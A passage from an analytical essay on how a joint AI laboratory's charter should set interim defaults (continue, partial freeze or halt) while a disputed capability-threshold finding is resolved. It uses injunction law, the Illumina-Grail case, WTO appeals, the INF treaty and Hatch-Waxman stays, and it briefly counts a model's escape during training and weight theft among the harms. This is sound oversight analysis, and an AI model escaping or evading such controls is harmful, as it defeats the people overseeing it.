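Without the duty to fund Grail, Illumina could have kept it separate while letting it run out of money. A laboratory could similarly obey a freeze but reassign all the staff and chips, leaving nothing to restart after a favourable ruling.

An outside firm, Mazars, monitored compliance. According to the European Commission's *Monitoring Trustee in Case M.10493* (2021), the Commission approved Mazars's appointment on 16 December. If the companies broke the rules, they risked fines of up to 10% of their annual worldwide turnover and daily penalties.

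The Commission acted much too slowly for a training run. It imposed the measures 72 days after Illumina closed the deal and approved the monitor 48 days later. If the joint laboratory's members worked at that speed from day 40, the freeze would begin on day 112 of a 120-day run and the monitor would arrive on day 160. The members need to write the terms of the freeze and appoint the monitor before any dispute begins.

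The measures also lasted much longer than the 12-month limit on the first set. The European Commission's *Commission decision withdrawing decisions in cases M.10188* (2024) gives the chronology. The Commission prohibited the merger in September 2022 and adopted a largely similar set the following month, days before the first expired. In October 2023 it ordered Illumina to give up Grail, with further rules to keep the companies apart until then. Illumina spun Grail off on 24 June 2024, almost 32 months after the first measures.

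Ten weeks later, the Commission lost the case. Grail had no turnover anywhere, so the deal didn't qualify for an ordinary EU review, and the Commission had relied instead on requests from national authorities. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Illumina-Grail merger* (2024) explains that the Commission couldn't accept those requests, because the national authorities had no power to examine the deal under their own laws. Three days after the judgment, the Commission withdrew all its decisions in the case, including the interim measures, the order to give up Grail and a fine of about €432 million on Illumina.

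The withdrawal didn't reunite the companies. Grail was already independent, and its shares were trading on Nasdaq. Grail's challenge to the 2021 interim measures ended without a ruling on their merits because there was no longer a decision to annul, according to a notice on EUR-Lex (2025), the EU's legal database. In April 2026 Grail sued the Commission for damages (Crofts, 2026, *Grail seeks EU damages, costs over illegal veto on Illumina deal*).

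The interim measures did keep Grail separable from Illumina. Two training runs would be harder to keep apart, since they may share a building, code and engineers. The bigger lesson is that the joint laboratory's charter has to establish who can order a freeze, how that power can be challenged quickly, and who pays if the order turns out to be unlawful. The laboratory shouldn't delete the checkpoint until that challenge is over.

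## Which default makes the cheaper mistake?

The orders that kept Illumina and Grail apart turned out to have no legal basis. But if the Commission had waited and the courts had then upheld its review, the two companies might have been too integrated to separate. An interim default for training can go wrong in the same two ways, by halting a harmless run or by letting a run continue after the model has crossed the threshold. Drafters have to compare the harm each mistake would do before they know which one they will make.

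### The formula judges use before a trial

Judges face this comparison when someone asks for a preliminary injunction, an order that binds the other side until the court decides the case. In 1978, the law professor John Leubsdorf set out the aim of minimising the expected amount of "legally unjustified irreparable harm". According to Brooks (2023), who attacks the usual approach, nearly all scholars accept that aim.

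Judge Richard Posner later wrote this as a formula. Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, was reviewing an injunction won by a distributor of surgical staplers after its supplier had suddenly dropped it. The distributor held at least $10 million of unsold staplers, and the supplier was close to insolvency, so the distributor might never have collected damages after a trial. Posner held that a judge should grant the injunction only if

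$$P\times H_p>(1-P)\times H_d$$

P is the probability that the claimant will win at trial. H_p is the irreparable harm to the claimant if the judge refuses the injunction, and H_d is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants it. P × H_p is the expected harm from wrongly refusing, and (1 − P) × H_d is the expected harm from wrongly granting. A claimant with a 40% chance of winning should get the injunction if H_p is more than 1.5 times H_d. Posner adds any harm to third parties to H_p if it would result from refusing the injunction, and to H_d if it would result from granting it.

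Harm is "irreparable" if the final judgment can't put it right. Bray (2026), in *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate*, would also exclude any cost covered by a bond, which is money the claimant puts up in advance to compensate the defendant if the injunction proves wrong. In the stapler case, the bond was $5 million. At the joint laboratory, a member state that demanded a halt could post a bond to cover the cost of idle chips, but money wouldn't restore the laboratory's lead over a rival.

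Leubsdorf (2007), in *Preliminary Injunctions*, defended the formula's approach against a proposal to grant an injunction to any plaintiff who has some claim and posts a large enough bond. If that proposal were applied to training, a rich member could stop a run on weak evidence.

Posner's formula can be applied to training by treating the party reporting the crossing as the claimant. P becomes p, the chance that the crossing is real. H_p becomes H, the daily harm from continuing if it is real, most of which would fall on people outside the laboratory. H_d becomes D, the daily loss from halting if the model is below the threshold. Halting then has a lower expected loss than continuing when pH is greater than (1 − p)D.

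### Adding a partial freeze

The charter can also specify a partial freeze, which prevents some of the harm and causes some of the losses of a full halt. Let r be the share of the harm that remains under the freeze, and c the share of a full halt's losses that the freeze causes.

| Default | Daily cost if the crossing is real | Daily cost if it isn't | Expected daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | H | 0 | pH |
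| Partial freeze | rH | cD | prH + (1 − p)cD |
| Interim halt | 0 | D | (1 − p)D |

A halt has a cost even when the threshold has been crossed. The table lists this cost as zero because Bray doesn't count the cost of obeying the law, and the members accepted that cost when they signed the charter.

The freeze is cheaper than continuing when prH + (1 − p)cD is less than pH. Rearranged, this becomes

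$$\frac{p}{1-p}>\frac{cD}{(1-r)H}$$

The halt is cheaper than the freeze when (1 − p)D is less than prH + (1 − p)cD, or

$$\frac{p}{1-p}>\frac{(1-c)D}{rH}$$

Suppose a day of wrongful training does ten times as much harm as a day of wrongful halting, so H = 10D. Suppose also that the freeze leaves 20% of the harm of wrongful training (r = 0.2) and does 30% of the harm of wrongful halting (c = 0.3). The right-hand sides are then 0.0375 and 0.35, which correspond to values of p of about 3.6% and 26%. Continuing does the least expected harm below 3.6%, the freeze does the least between 3.6% and 26%, and the halt does the least above 26%. Without the freeze, halting becomes better than continuing at about 9%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured r or c for a real training run.

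The freeze has a range of its own only if the first switch comes before the second:

$$\frac{c}{1-r}<\frac{1-c}{r}$$

Multiplying out gives cr < 1 − c − r + cr, which simplifies to

$$c+r<1$$

Because H and D cancel out, members who disagree completely about how dangerous the model is can still agree on whether a freeze is worth having. They only need to ask whether the share of the harm it removes is larger than the share of the cost it imposes. A freeze that removes 20% of the harm for 30% of the cost is not the best choice at any value of p.

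If staff can get around the freeze through loopholes such as a sister run, so that r is really 50% rather than 20%, the switch points move to 5.7% and 12%. The freeze is then the best option over a narrower range, because it is less attractive compared with both alternatives.

The members still need a value for p, and they can't get it by counting how many evaluators say yes. Suppose a test gives a positive result in 80% of cases where the model has crossed the threshold and 20% where it hasn't. After a positive result, a member who initially thought a crossing was 10% likely should raise that estimate to 31%, which favours a halt in the example. A member who started at 5% should raise it to 17%, which favours a freeze. The two could therefore agree on what the test measured and still want different defaults.

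### When the costs change during a dispute

H can grow if training continues and the model improves. D can grow too, because a longer halt makes it more likely that staff leave and rivals catch up.

The table shows how the switches in the example move.

| Change during the dispute | Freeze beats continuing above | Halt beats freeze above |
|---|---|---|
| None (H = 10D) | 3.6% | 26% |
| H doubles, and the freeze still leaves 20% of it | 1.8% | 15% |
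| H doubles only if training continues | 1.6% | 26% |
| D doubles | 7.0% | 41% |
| H and D both double | 3.6% | 26% |

The second and third rows differ because a freeze can stop H from growing. If the freeze stops reinforcement learning and the day-40 model doesn't change, the remaining harm stays at 2D a day. A long dispute then strengthens the case for freezing over continuing, but not the case for a full halt. If smaller runs keep improving similar models, the remaining harm grows too, and a freeze that was the best choice on day 40 may not be by day 62. At p = 20%, the halt becomes the better choice once H has grown by 40%.

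If D grows faster than H, which is quite plausible when the run is on the flat part of its curve, both switches rise. The case for stopping early in a dispute is therefore stronger than the case for staying stopped indefinitely.

### What the sum leaves out: room to change course

The comparison so far treats the default as a single choice for the whole dispute. But the evaluators will learn more as they work, and some choices leave more room to use what they learn. Economists call this advantage quasi-option value, which the OECD describes as the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry developed it the same year. Their standard example is whether to develop wild land. Preserving the land for now keeps both options open,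 because the owners can still build later but can't restore the wilderness once they have built.

Waiting for the answer can be worth a lot. Suppose further training would cause an irreversible loss of 100 if the crossing is real, while abandoning the run would cause a loss of 20 if it isn't. If the probability that the crossing is real is 15%, the expected loss is 15 from continuing and 17 from abandoning the run, so a laboratory that had to make a single, final choice should continue. But if it can halt for a week, losing 2 if the model is below the threshold, and the evaluators will know the answer for certain by then, the expected loss from waiting is 1.7.

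If the evaluators learn nothing during the week, though, the laboratory loses 1.7 and then faces the same choice, for a total loss of 16.7. It would have done better to continue from the start. Waiting has option value only if someone uses the time to learn something relevant. In a dispute about what "many" means, that might be a quick ruling on the wording.

Arrow and Fisher also assumed that information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land, which *Quasi-Option Value* (Hanemann, 1985) calls "independent learning". This assumption may not hold for training. Evaluators can gather much of the evidence about the day-40 model by testing a saved checkpoint while the run is stopped. But they can't see how quickly its hacking skill would rise over the next 1,000 steps without training it for those steps. If that is the disputed question, a complete halt also keeps evaluators from getting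 some of the evidence they need, and a small, supervised continuation may be worth more than waiting.

Courts have the same flexibility. Bray points out that a judge can grant an injunction for a day, a week or a month and revise it as evidence arrives, and argues that current practice doesn't emphasise this enough. Brooks would drop the weighing of harms and have courts consider only which side is probably right and how much room each order leaves to reverse course. In his example, a judge would narrowly allow an execution today but thinks there is a 40% chance that further evidence will persuade her it is unconstitutional. She should postpone it, because she can reverse a postponement.

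### Gains that nobody can take back

A wrong decision can also give someone a benefit that the final ruling can't remove. Lichtman (2007), in *Irreparable Benefits*, argues that courts ignore half of the problem by counting only irreparable losses. His example is a company that continues research which infringes a patent. The patent holder loses, but the infringer also gains knowledge it shouldn't have had, and this weakens its incentive to invent a lawful alternative. Lichtman's version of Posner's rule is

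$$P\,(H_p+B_d)>(1-P)\,(H_d+B_p)$$

B_d is the defendant's irreparable benefit if the court wrongly refuses the injunction. At the joint laboratory, this is what the staff learn from training that should have stopped. B_p is the claimant's irreparable benefit if the court wrongly grants the injunction, which here is the advantage a rival gains while the laboratory is wrongly halted.

These benefits can noticeably change the answer. In the two-way version of the example, where H = 10D, halting beats continuing when the chance that training is wrongful exceeds 9%. Suppose a wrongful halt also gives a member's national programme an advantage worth D, and wrongful training gives the laboratory knowledge worth 2D. Halting then beats continuing only above 14%, because the member's gain doubles the harm of a wrongful halt, while the laboratory's gain adds only a fifth to the much larger harm of wrongful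 training.

If D already includes the laboratory's lost lead, adding the rival's gain may count that lead twice. Lichtman replies that gains and losses rarely match once they are hard to value. He also shows that the formula reduces to Posner's if each side's loss exactly equals the other's gain. But this symmetry is unlikely in a dispute about a dangerous model, because most of H falls on people who aren't competing with the laboratory.

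Two responses in the Yale Law Journal's online pages accept Lichtman's idea but give it less weight. Ben-Shahar's *Against Irreparable Benefits* (2007) calls Lichtman's argument valid but perhaps overstated, and *The Relative Weight of Irreparable Benefits* (2007) argues that irreparable gains are less troubling than losses and easier to miscalculate. That seems right for unintended knowledge in general, but a member that could gain from a wrongful halt is a bigger concern because it may also be the one demanding the halt.

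### Can anyone estimate the harm?

Judge Swygert, who dissented in the stapler case, complained that Posner never explained how to measure any of his variables or put numbers on them. He thought the formula would give judges a false sense of security and encourage lawyers to "dress their arguments in quantitative clothing". Posner had already conceded that judges usually can't quantify the factors, and offered the formula as an aid to thinking about how they relate.

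Swygert's objection is stronger for AI because nobody has a record of past cases to consult. But the members may not need a precise figure. With the same freeze as before and p = 10%, the freeze has the lowest expected loss for any H between about 3.4D and 31.5D. Members whose estimates differ by a factor of nine could therefore choose the same default. If one member thinks H is 5D and another thinks it is 5,000D, the formula can't settle their argument, but they can use it to see where they disagree.

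The charter also implies a rough lower limit on H. Its members agreed to stop after a confirmed crossing, so they presumably accept that continuing would then do at least as much harm as stopping, which means H should be at least D. If H equals D, the example's freeze beats continuing once p exceeds 27%, and the halt beats the freeze only above 78%. A member that puts the chance of a crossing at 50% would then have trouble justifying unrestricted training, unless it thinks the proposed freeze would prevent much less harm or be much more burdensome than the example assumes.

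Catastrophic risks cause a worse problem because the answer can depend entirely on a tiny probability. Suppose D is $5 million, roughly the daily cost of 100,000 idle chips at the price assumed earlier, and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. If a real crossing gives each extra day of training a one-in-a-million chance of causing that catastrophe, H is $10 million, or 2D, and the halt beats the freeze only when p exceeds 64%. If the chance is one in 10,000, H is 200D and the cutoff falls to 1.7%. Evaluators could not determine which of those chances is correct with any existing test.

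Part of the answer is to count only what could happen before the ruling or what the ruling couldn't undo. H then excludes misuse of the model after its release, because the ruling would come first. It still includes the model's escape during training and the theft of its weights, and the members have to use their own judgment about those dangers because the formula can't settle them.

Pausing could also lead to a catastrophe. A member that expects a careless rival to overtake a halted laboratory will add that danger to D, and the answer then depends on the ratio of two very uncertain numbers. I doubt more precise arithmetic would help then.

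Pausing could also do irreversible damage. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has noted that irreversible harm can occur in both directions, and Comparative Patent Remedies (2018), a law blog, gives the example of an injunction that drives a company out of business when the bond doesn't fully compensate it. The stapler case came close to this. According to Swygert, the supplier dismissed its employees after the first temporary order, and a receiver took over within a week. But Posner doubted that the injunction had caused the later bankruptcy, and the trial judge thought the company had been near insolvency long before.

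Drafters can include such losses in D, and a funding duty like Illumina's would reduce them. A laboratory with a saved checkpoint is also better off than a bankrupt manufacturer, at least for the first few weeks.

Brooks has a more basic objection to multiplying p by H. He argues that the law already reflects society's judgment about which harms matter, so a judge who weighs the harms again before trial replaces the law with a personal view of policy. This is a good reason to be wary of an interim panel that dislikes the charter's threshold. The objection applies much less to the charter's drafters, because weighing harms is their job.

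His objection also shows when the formula applies to training. If the teams disagree about whether the model can break into hardened systems, p is the chance that a danger exists, so it makes sense to multiply it by the harm. If they agree about what the model can do and dispute only whether it has attacked "many" systems, p is the chance of winning an argument about wording, and the model is equally dangerous whoever wins.

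### Weighing each case or fixing the default by law

A charter could have a panel apply the formula to each dispute, or it could set one default for all of them. Some fixed defaults in European law give a challenge suspensory effect, meaning that filing it stops the challenged decision from applying, and others do not.

Under Article 278 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, challenging a decision in the EU's courts does not automatically suspend it, so Grail's challenge to the Commission's interim measures didn't lift them. The court can suspend a decision if circumstances require it, but the applicant normally has to show an arguable case and a risk of serious, irreparable harm. The judges then weigh the interests involved.

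Germany's Code of Administrative Court Procedure has the opposite default. Under Section 80, filing an objection to an administrative decision or suing to annul it normally suspends the decision. This doesn't apply to taxes and other public charges, urgent police measures, or other cases specified by statute. An authority can also order immediate enforcement in the public interest or a party's overriding interest, usually with written reasons, but a court can then restore the suspension.

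Neither rule consistently favours training or halting, because the result depends on which decision someone challenges.

| Decision and challenger | No suspensory effect, as in Article 278 | Suspensory effect, as in section 80 |
|---|---|---|
| An inspector orders a halt, and the laboratory challenges it | Training stays stopped | Training resumes |
| An inspector allows training, and a member state challenges it | Training continues | Training stops |

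A charter that copied either rule would give a great deal of power to the inspector's first decision or the first objection to it. It also wouldn't cover day 40 at the joint laboratory, when there is a disputed report but no decision to challenge. The charter needs to specify which activity stops or continues, and that the default begins with the report.

Weighing each case individually allows for differences between disputes, but someone has to do it quickly and well. Bray finds in *The Purpose of the Preliminary Injunction* that American federal courts increasingly look only at who is likely to win. A panel at the joint laboratory could easily do the same and spend its first hearing on which team is right, the question the evaluators need more time to answer.

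The panel also needs a default while it deliberates. Suppose p is 2% in half of all disputes and 40% in the other half, with the other numbers as before. The average daily costs are:

| Approach | Average daily cost |
|---|---|
| Continue in every dispute | 2.10D |
| Halt in every dispute | 0.79D |
| Freeze in every dispute | 0.66D |
| Choose the cheapest default in each dispute | 0.40D |

Choosing case by case can be worse than freezing training throughout the dispute if training continues while the panel decides. Suppose the panel takes five days of a 22-day dispute. If training continues during those days, the total loss is 17.3D, compared with 14.5D for a freeze throughout. If training is frozen during those days and the panel then chooses, the total falls to 10.1D. Both case-by-case totals assume that the panel always judges p correctly, so the results would be worse in practice.

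Germany's automatic rule, with limited exceptions and quick access to a judge, is therefore a useful model even for a charter that chooses a different default. The joint laboratory could freeze the run as soon as a qualifying report arrives, then let a panel lift or tighten the freeze with written reasons. The panel should include its estimate of p and the harms it counted, so that it can revise the order when the evaluators learn more.

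## Who gains from prolonging the dispute under each default?

The parties can often prolong a dispute by appealing, asking for another hearing or being slow with documents, and the interim default largely determines which of them has a reason to. A comparison of daily losses misses this because it treats the length of the dispute as fixed.

Under a continue default, a developer that expects to lose the dispute benefits from delay because it can keep training until the ruling. It is also well placed to slow the evaluators down, since it holds the checkpoint and records they need. Under an interim halt, the same developer has a strong reason to hand everything over quickly, and its rivals benefit from delay instead. For the joint laboratory, these rivals may include member states with their own laboratories. Under a partial freeze, both sides gain something from delay, because the developer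 continues the permitted work while its rivals catch up on the rest.

A party can prolong the dispute in good faith. It can sincerely believe in its case, think it will probably lose, and prefer to lose in three months rather than now.

### When a weak case is worth fighting

Let v be the value of one day's delay to the party that wants it, T the number of days, C the cost of fighting, q the chance of losing and F the penalty for losing. Ignoring the value of winning, prolonging the dispute pays when

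$$vT-C>qF$$

Suppose delay is worth 5 units a day to a party for 100 days, fighting costs 50, and the party has a 90% chance of losing and paying a penalty F. Before any penalty, it comes out 500 − 50 = 450 ahead. The expected penalty is 0.9F, so fighting is worthwhile unless F exceeds 500. If the dispute lasts only 30 days, the party is 100 ahead before any penalty, and a penalty of about 111 is enough to deter it. At 10 days, the delay only just covers the cost of the fight, so the charter needs no penalty.

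A partial freeze splits the 5 units, and the assumed split in the table is 2 for the developer and 3 for its rivals. The other numbers are unchanged.

| Who wants delay | Value of a day | Penalty needed at 100 days | Penalty needed at 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, continue default | 5 | 500 | 111 |
| Rival, interim halt | 5 | 500 | 111 |
| Developer, partial freeze | 2 | 167 | 11 |
| Rival, partial freeze | 3 | 278 | 44 |

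Smaller penalties are enough under a freeze, but the charter must provide for them against either side. In practice, v will also differ between the parties. A member state whose national programme is a few weeks behind might value a day of halting far more than the developer values a day of training.

Heavy penalties also discourage challenges that the charter should welcome. Without a penalty, a member with an even chance of winning and nothing to gain from delay will challenge if it values winning at more than 100, which is twice the cost of challenging. A penalty of 500 raises that figure to 600.

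### Appeals that nobody can hear

World Trade Organization (WTO) disputes show what can happen when the contested activity, in this case a tariff or subsidy rather than AI training, continues by default and delay carries almost no penalty. When one member challenges another's trade measure, the measure usually stays in force while a panel hears the case. If the measure is found illegal, the losing government has to change it but owes nothing for the years it applied, because WTO remedies are only prospective, as *Appeals after the Appellate Body* (Pahis, 2024) explains.

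Until 2019, WTO appeals eventually ended. That year the Appellate Body lost the members it needed to hear cases, because the United States had blocked new appointments. Governments can still appeal "into the void", as trade lawyers call it, and a panel's ruling can't take effect until the appeal is over, so T in the equation no longer has an upper limit.

Pahis counted 25 panel reports from 2020 to 2022. In 22 of those disputes, the parties had no standing agreement to send appeals to arbitration, and in 18 of the 22 someone appealed into the void. WTO members also appealed most rulings before the crisis, so that rate alone proves little. It is more revealing that the government defending its measure filed 17 of the 18 appeals. Where governments had agreed to binding arbitration, the losing government appealed in only two of five disputes. This contrast is what the model predicts, though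 the numbers are small and Pahis treats it as anecdotal.

In one unusually clear recent case, China complained in March 2024 about American tax credits that paid clean-energy projects a bonus for using domestic materials. The United States didn't dispute that the bonuses broke the rules China cited, and its only defence was an exception for protecting public morals (Naidu, 2026, *Into the Void*). A WTO panel rejected that defence on 30 January 2026. It recommended that the United States withdraw the credits by 1 October (Palmer and Tamborrino, 2026, *WTO sides with China in clean energy dispute against US*).

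The United States appealed 24 days after the ruling. WTO's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles* (2026) records that the chair then took adoption of the ruling off the agenda, so the October date never became binding. Naidu, of the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, concludes that a government that can keep a measure in place indefinitely this way has little need for a good legal defence.

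The American government would describe the case differently. The Office of the US Trade Representative responded that the ruling underscored its doubts about whether the WTO can regulate trade in a world of severe imbalances. A quicker appeal may not make a government that rejects the forum any more willing to accept a ruling. This limits the model, which assumes that the loser will eventually obey.

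The European Union has both complained about an appeal that held up a dispute and filed appeals of its own. In February 2026 it complained that Indonesia was blocking a final resolution of a dispute over raw materials (EU, 2026), in which Indonesia had appealed in 2022, according to the WTO's annual report. Yet the EU had itself appealed a ruling in Indonesia's favour on biodiesel in September 2025 (Bahamas Trade Info, *EU appeals dispute panel report regarding duties on imports of biodiesel*, 2025) and another two months later (The Jakarta Post, *EU appeals WTO ruling in Indonesia steel standoff*, 2025).

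The EU (2026) thanked a panel that upheld almost all of its duties on Indonesian fatty acids. Freight News' *WTO members adopt panel report regarding EU duties on fatty acids* (2026) reported that members adopted the panel's report on 28 August 2026. The EU's attitude to appeals depended on its position in each case, so a charter can't rely on choosing members who say they dislike delay.

Not every government delays, though. Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026) reports that members had made four appeals into the void in the past year, according to the head of the WTO's legal division, who was speaking in September 2026. He or she added that many members had chosen not to appeal so that rulings could take effect. A government that expects to bring cases has some reason to preserve the system. But governments haven't managed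 to repair it. On 24 November 2026, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members that the WTO start filling the vacancies. It was the 102nd such proposal, and the United States again refused, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

The joint laboratory could create the same problem by letting the developer appeal to a body whose members the developer's government can refuse to appoint. That government could keep the run going under a continue default by refusing to fill a seat, and a rival government could do the same to keep the run stopped under an interim halt.

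### Five years of argument over a missile

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, nobody had the power to rule on disputes, so there were no appeals to block. The treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In its annual compliance report of July 2014, the US State Department accused Russia of having tested a cruise missile that broke the ban. Russia denied it and accused the United States of its own violations, including missile-defence launchers in Europe that Russia said could fire banned missiles.

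The treaty gave the two governments a commission to discuss compliance in, but the commission couldn't decide who was right or order anyone to stop. By late 2018 American officials said Russia had deployed several battalions of the missile. In December the United States gave Russia 60 days to comply. It suspended its own obligations in February 2019 and gave the six months' notice required to leave. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019, five years after the accusation.

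Under a continue default, Russia had those five years whether or not the American finding was right. If it was right, Russia gained the time while the United States remained bound by the treaty. If it was wrong, Russia had no violation to stop, and the United States left the treaty over a false accusation.

Leaving the treaty was also an awkward penalty because it freed Russia, as well as the United States, from the ban. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile with a previously banned range. A country that values an agreement will hesitate to punish a violation by ending it, and a violator can count on this. Members of the joint laboratory would face the same choice if their only response to a long dispute was to withdraw their staff and money.

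An arms race moves slowly compared with a 120-day training run. An accused laboratory would need only three months of delay to finish the run, not five years.

### A 30-month halt that companies could repeat

American drug law has a halt default that rewards patent holders for delay. The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 lets a company seek approval for a generic copy of a drug before the patents on the original expire, if it certifies that the patents are invalid or that its copy doesn't infringe them. If the patent holder sues within 45 days, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally can't approve the copy for 30 months unless the generic company wins in court sooner. The patent holder doesn't have to persuade a judge that the halt is justified or post a bond, and it faces no competition from that copy while the halt lasts.

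The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition agency, studied whether companies could use this stay and other provisions to delay or deter cheaper copies, and published the results in July 2002. In testimony that October, the FTC (2002) reported that brand-name companies had sued the first generic applicant for 72% of the drugs examined. The generic companies had won 73% of the cases that courts had decided.

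So the patent holders usually lost the cases that reached a ruling, but the law had protected their sales during the litigation. This fits the model, but it doesn't prove the lawsuits were insincere. The 73% leaves out settlements, which may include the cases with the strongest patents, and district courts hadn't yet ruled in 30% of the lawsuits.

The incentive is still large. If a stay protects $1 million of profit a day and the lawsuit costs $10 million, the patent holder is $903 million ahead after 30 months (about 913 days), before any penalty. With a 73% chance of losing, the lawsuit would be unprofitable on average only if the penalty for losing exceeded about $1.2 billion. These dollar figures are invented, but for a successful drug, no realistic order to pay the other side's legal fees would come close to that amount.

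Some brand-name companies also obtained more than one stay. The FTC described how a company could list another patent after a generic company had applied, which obliged the applicant to certify against that patent too. If the brand-name company sued again within 45 days, it got another 30-month stay. The FTC called the record of multiple stays problematic and recommended a single stay per drug for each generic application, covering only patents listed before the application. A Senate bill at the time also allowed one stay but would have let fewer patents qualify, according to the Pink Sheet (2002), a pharmaceutical trade publication.

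Congress passed the reform in November 2003, about 16 months after the study. The agency's chairman was still presenting the study's recommendations to senators that June, in Muris (2003), *Testimony of The Honorable Timothy J. Muris*. The reform limited the stay to patents that the patent holder had submitted to the FDA before the generic company applied. The patent holder still gets one long stay, but can't get more by listing additional patents against the same application.

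A charter could copy this limit by allowing one halt per finding, but a model changes during training, unlike an approved pill formula. Suppose the final ruling clears the day-40 checkpoint, and on day 70 an evaluator finds that the model has gained a new capability. A rule allowing only one halt per run would force the laboratory to ignore this. The rule should instead bar a second halt for the same checkpoint and the same evidence. A new halt would require a test result that didn't exist at the time of the first ruling, preferably from evaluators who don't work for the member that lost.

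Hatch-Waxman also discourages stalling by letting a court shorten or lengthen the 30 months if either party fails to cooperate reasonably in moving the case along. A judge can see that a party keeps missing deadlines without deciding whose patent argument is better. At the joint laboratory, a panel could lift a halt early if the member that demanded it was slow, or impose one if the developer withheld the checkpoint.

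### A 100-day halt on government contracts

The US government has a much shorter halt for disputes over its own contracts. A company that loses a competition can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), an arm of Congress. If the company files promptly, the contracting agency normally has to suspend work on the new contract until GAO decides, and the law gives GAO 100 days to do so. The contracting agency can override the suspension by finding in writing that urgent and compelling circumstances, or the best interests of the United States, require the work to go ahead.

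The protester may be the company that held the previous contract. Agencies often extend that contract to keep the service running, so a company that lost the new competition can earn up to 100 more days of income by protesting.

The available figures don't suggest that companies abuse the halt on a large scale. GAO (2025) counted 1,688 new cases in the 2025 fiscal year, 6% fewer than the year before, and said it had decided every protest within 100 days. Filings have fallen 39% since 2016, according to *Annual GAO Bid Protest Statistics*, a summary by the law firm Jenner & Block.

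GAO ruled on the merits in 380 cases and upheld 53 protests, or 14%. Agencies often fix a problem voluntarily before GAO rules, and counting those cases, protesters got some form of relief 52% of the time. The 86% of protests that failed on the merits therefore shouldn't be assumed to be attempts at delay, and a charter that punished every failed challenge would punish people whose stronger cases had already settled. The statistics also don't separate incumbents from other protesters, so they can't show how many companies filed mainly to keep working.

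Congress has nonetheless acted against incumbents. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, signed in December 2025, directs the Pentagon to let contracting officers withhold up to 5% of an incumbent's pay for work it keeps because of its own protest. The incumbent forfeits the money if GAO dismisses the protest for lacking a reasonable legal or factual basis.

This penalty targets the right incentive but looks small. If the extended work earns a 10% profit, forfeiting 5% of the payments takes away half the profit. A baseless protest would still make money if the legal fees were less than the remaining half. The penalty also applies only to protests that GAO finds baseless, so a weak but arguable protest carries no extra risk. In the 100-day illustration, if the deciding body found only a third of losing challenges baseless, the chance of paying the penalty would fall from 90% to 30%,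 and the necessary penalty would rise from 500 to 1,500.

### What happens when the halt doesn't apply

One protest in the GAO report shows what the winner can lose without a halt. The Air Force required bidders for portable satellite terminals to offer equipment that was already certified when they submitted their proposals. ATP Gov offered certified terminals for about $300 million. iGov Technologies won with a bid of about $180 million, although its terminals still needed recertification.

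ATP protested more than five days after the agency's debriefing, so the automatic suspension didn't apply and iGov kept working. GAO upheld the protest on 12 December 2024 and recommended that the Air Force reassess the proposals or rewrite the requirements and start again. More than a month later the Air Force asked for a different remedy, arguing that iGov was already performing the contract and that changing course would bring extra costs and unacceptable delay. It didn't claim that GAO had made any error of fact or law.

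GAO pointed out that the Air Force had made those costs and delays worse by letting the work continue while it waited to object. The Air Force still refused to rerun the competition. It agreed to pay ATP's protest costs, but GAO concluded that ATP was left without effective relief.

The agency had reasons beyond delay, including a much lower price and terminals with more of the features it wanted. But the continued work gave it an argument it didn't have on the first day. A developer that trained from day 40 to day 110 could make the same argument by pointing out how much it had spent and how little of the run was left. To prevent this, the charter could bar the deciding body from considering any money or computing the developer committed after the contested finding, so that the developer would continue at its own risk.

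### Taking the profit out of delay

**Cost-shifting**, which makes the loser pay the winner's costs, is the mildest remedy. If each side spends 50, it adds a penalty of 50, which is enough in the illustration only if the dispute lasts less than 19 days. It discourages trivial complaints in a quick procedure. The added cost won't deter a government that thinks its technological lead is at stake, so cost-shifting suits companies much better than states.

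A bond can be much larger, but it discourages delay only if it exceeds what the challenger could gain by delaying. That gain may be very different from the losses a court's bond is meant to cover. At the price assumed earlier, 100,000 idle chips cost $4.8 million a day, but a rival state might value each day of a halt at ten times that.

A bond is easier to collect from a state than a penalty, because a neutral account already holds the money. Collecting a penalty from an unwilling government is difficult, partly because the law often shields its property from seizure. Scaling the bond to each member's share of the laboratory's budget would reduce the advantage that bonds give rich members, though a very rich member might still be willing to lose the money. The charter should exempt its own evaluators from bonds, because they don't profit from a halt and the members need them to report what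 they find.

**Standing rules** determine who can start or prolong a dispute. At the WTO, 24 members reserved the right to take part in the American tax-credit case as third parties, but only China and the United States could have appealed. The joint laboratory could likewise let any member submit evidence but let only the parties ask for more time. It could also require a second member, one without a national AI programme, to support any request to extend a halt. States can accept such a rule because it doesn't require them to pay anyone. But members of the same alliance may support each other's requests, so the rule offers less protection at a laboratory with two rival blocs.

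A more direct remedy is to require any member that demands a halt to pause comparable training at home until the ruling. It then can't use the halt to catch up, so v falls towards zero. A member that is truly alarmed should find this easier to accept than one that wants time for its own programme. The other members would still need to check that the training at home had stopped, which is hard outside the joint laboratory. A government could also avoid the duty by moving its work to a company in a country that never signed the charter.

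**Adding the days of delay to any later halt** works without money. Suppose a developer prolongs a dispute under a continue default, loses, and has to stay stopped one extra day for each day it gained. If a day of training is worth 5 whenever it occurs, the developer's expected profit from the delay is

$$5T-50-0.9\times5T=0.5T-50$$

The developer loses 35 days if the delay lasts 30 days and breaks even at 100. Beyond 100 days it would gain from delay again, because it still has a 10% chance of avoiding the extra halt. Adding 1.2 days to the halt for each day of delay removes that incentive, since the expected addition is 0.9 × 1.2, or 1.08 days, for each day gained. Unlike a fixed fine, this penalty grows with the length of the dispute, and nobody has to estimate in advance what a day of training is worth to the developer.

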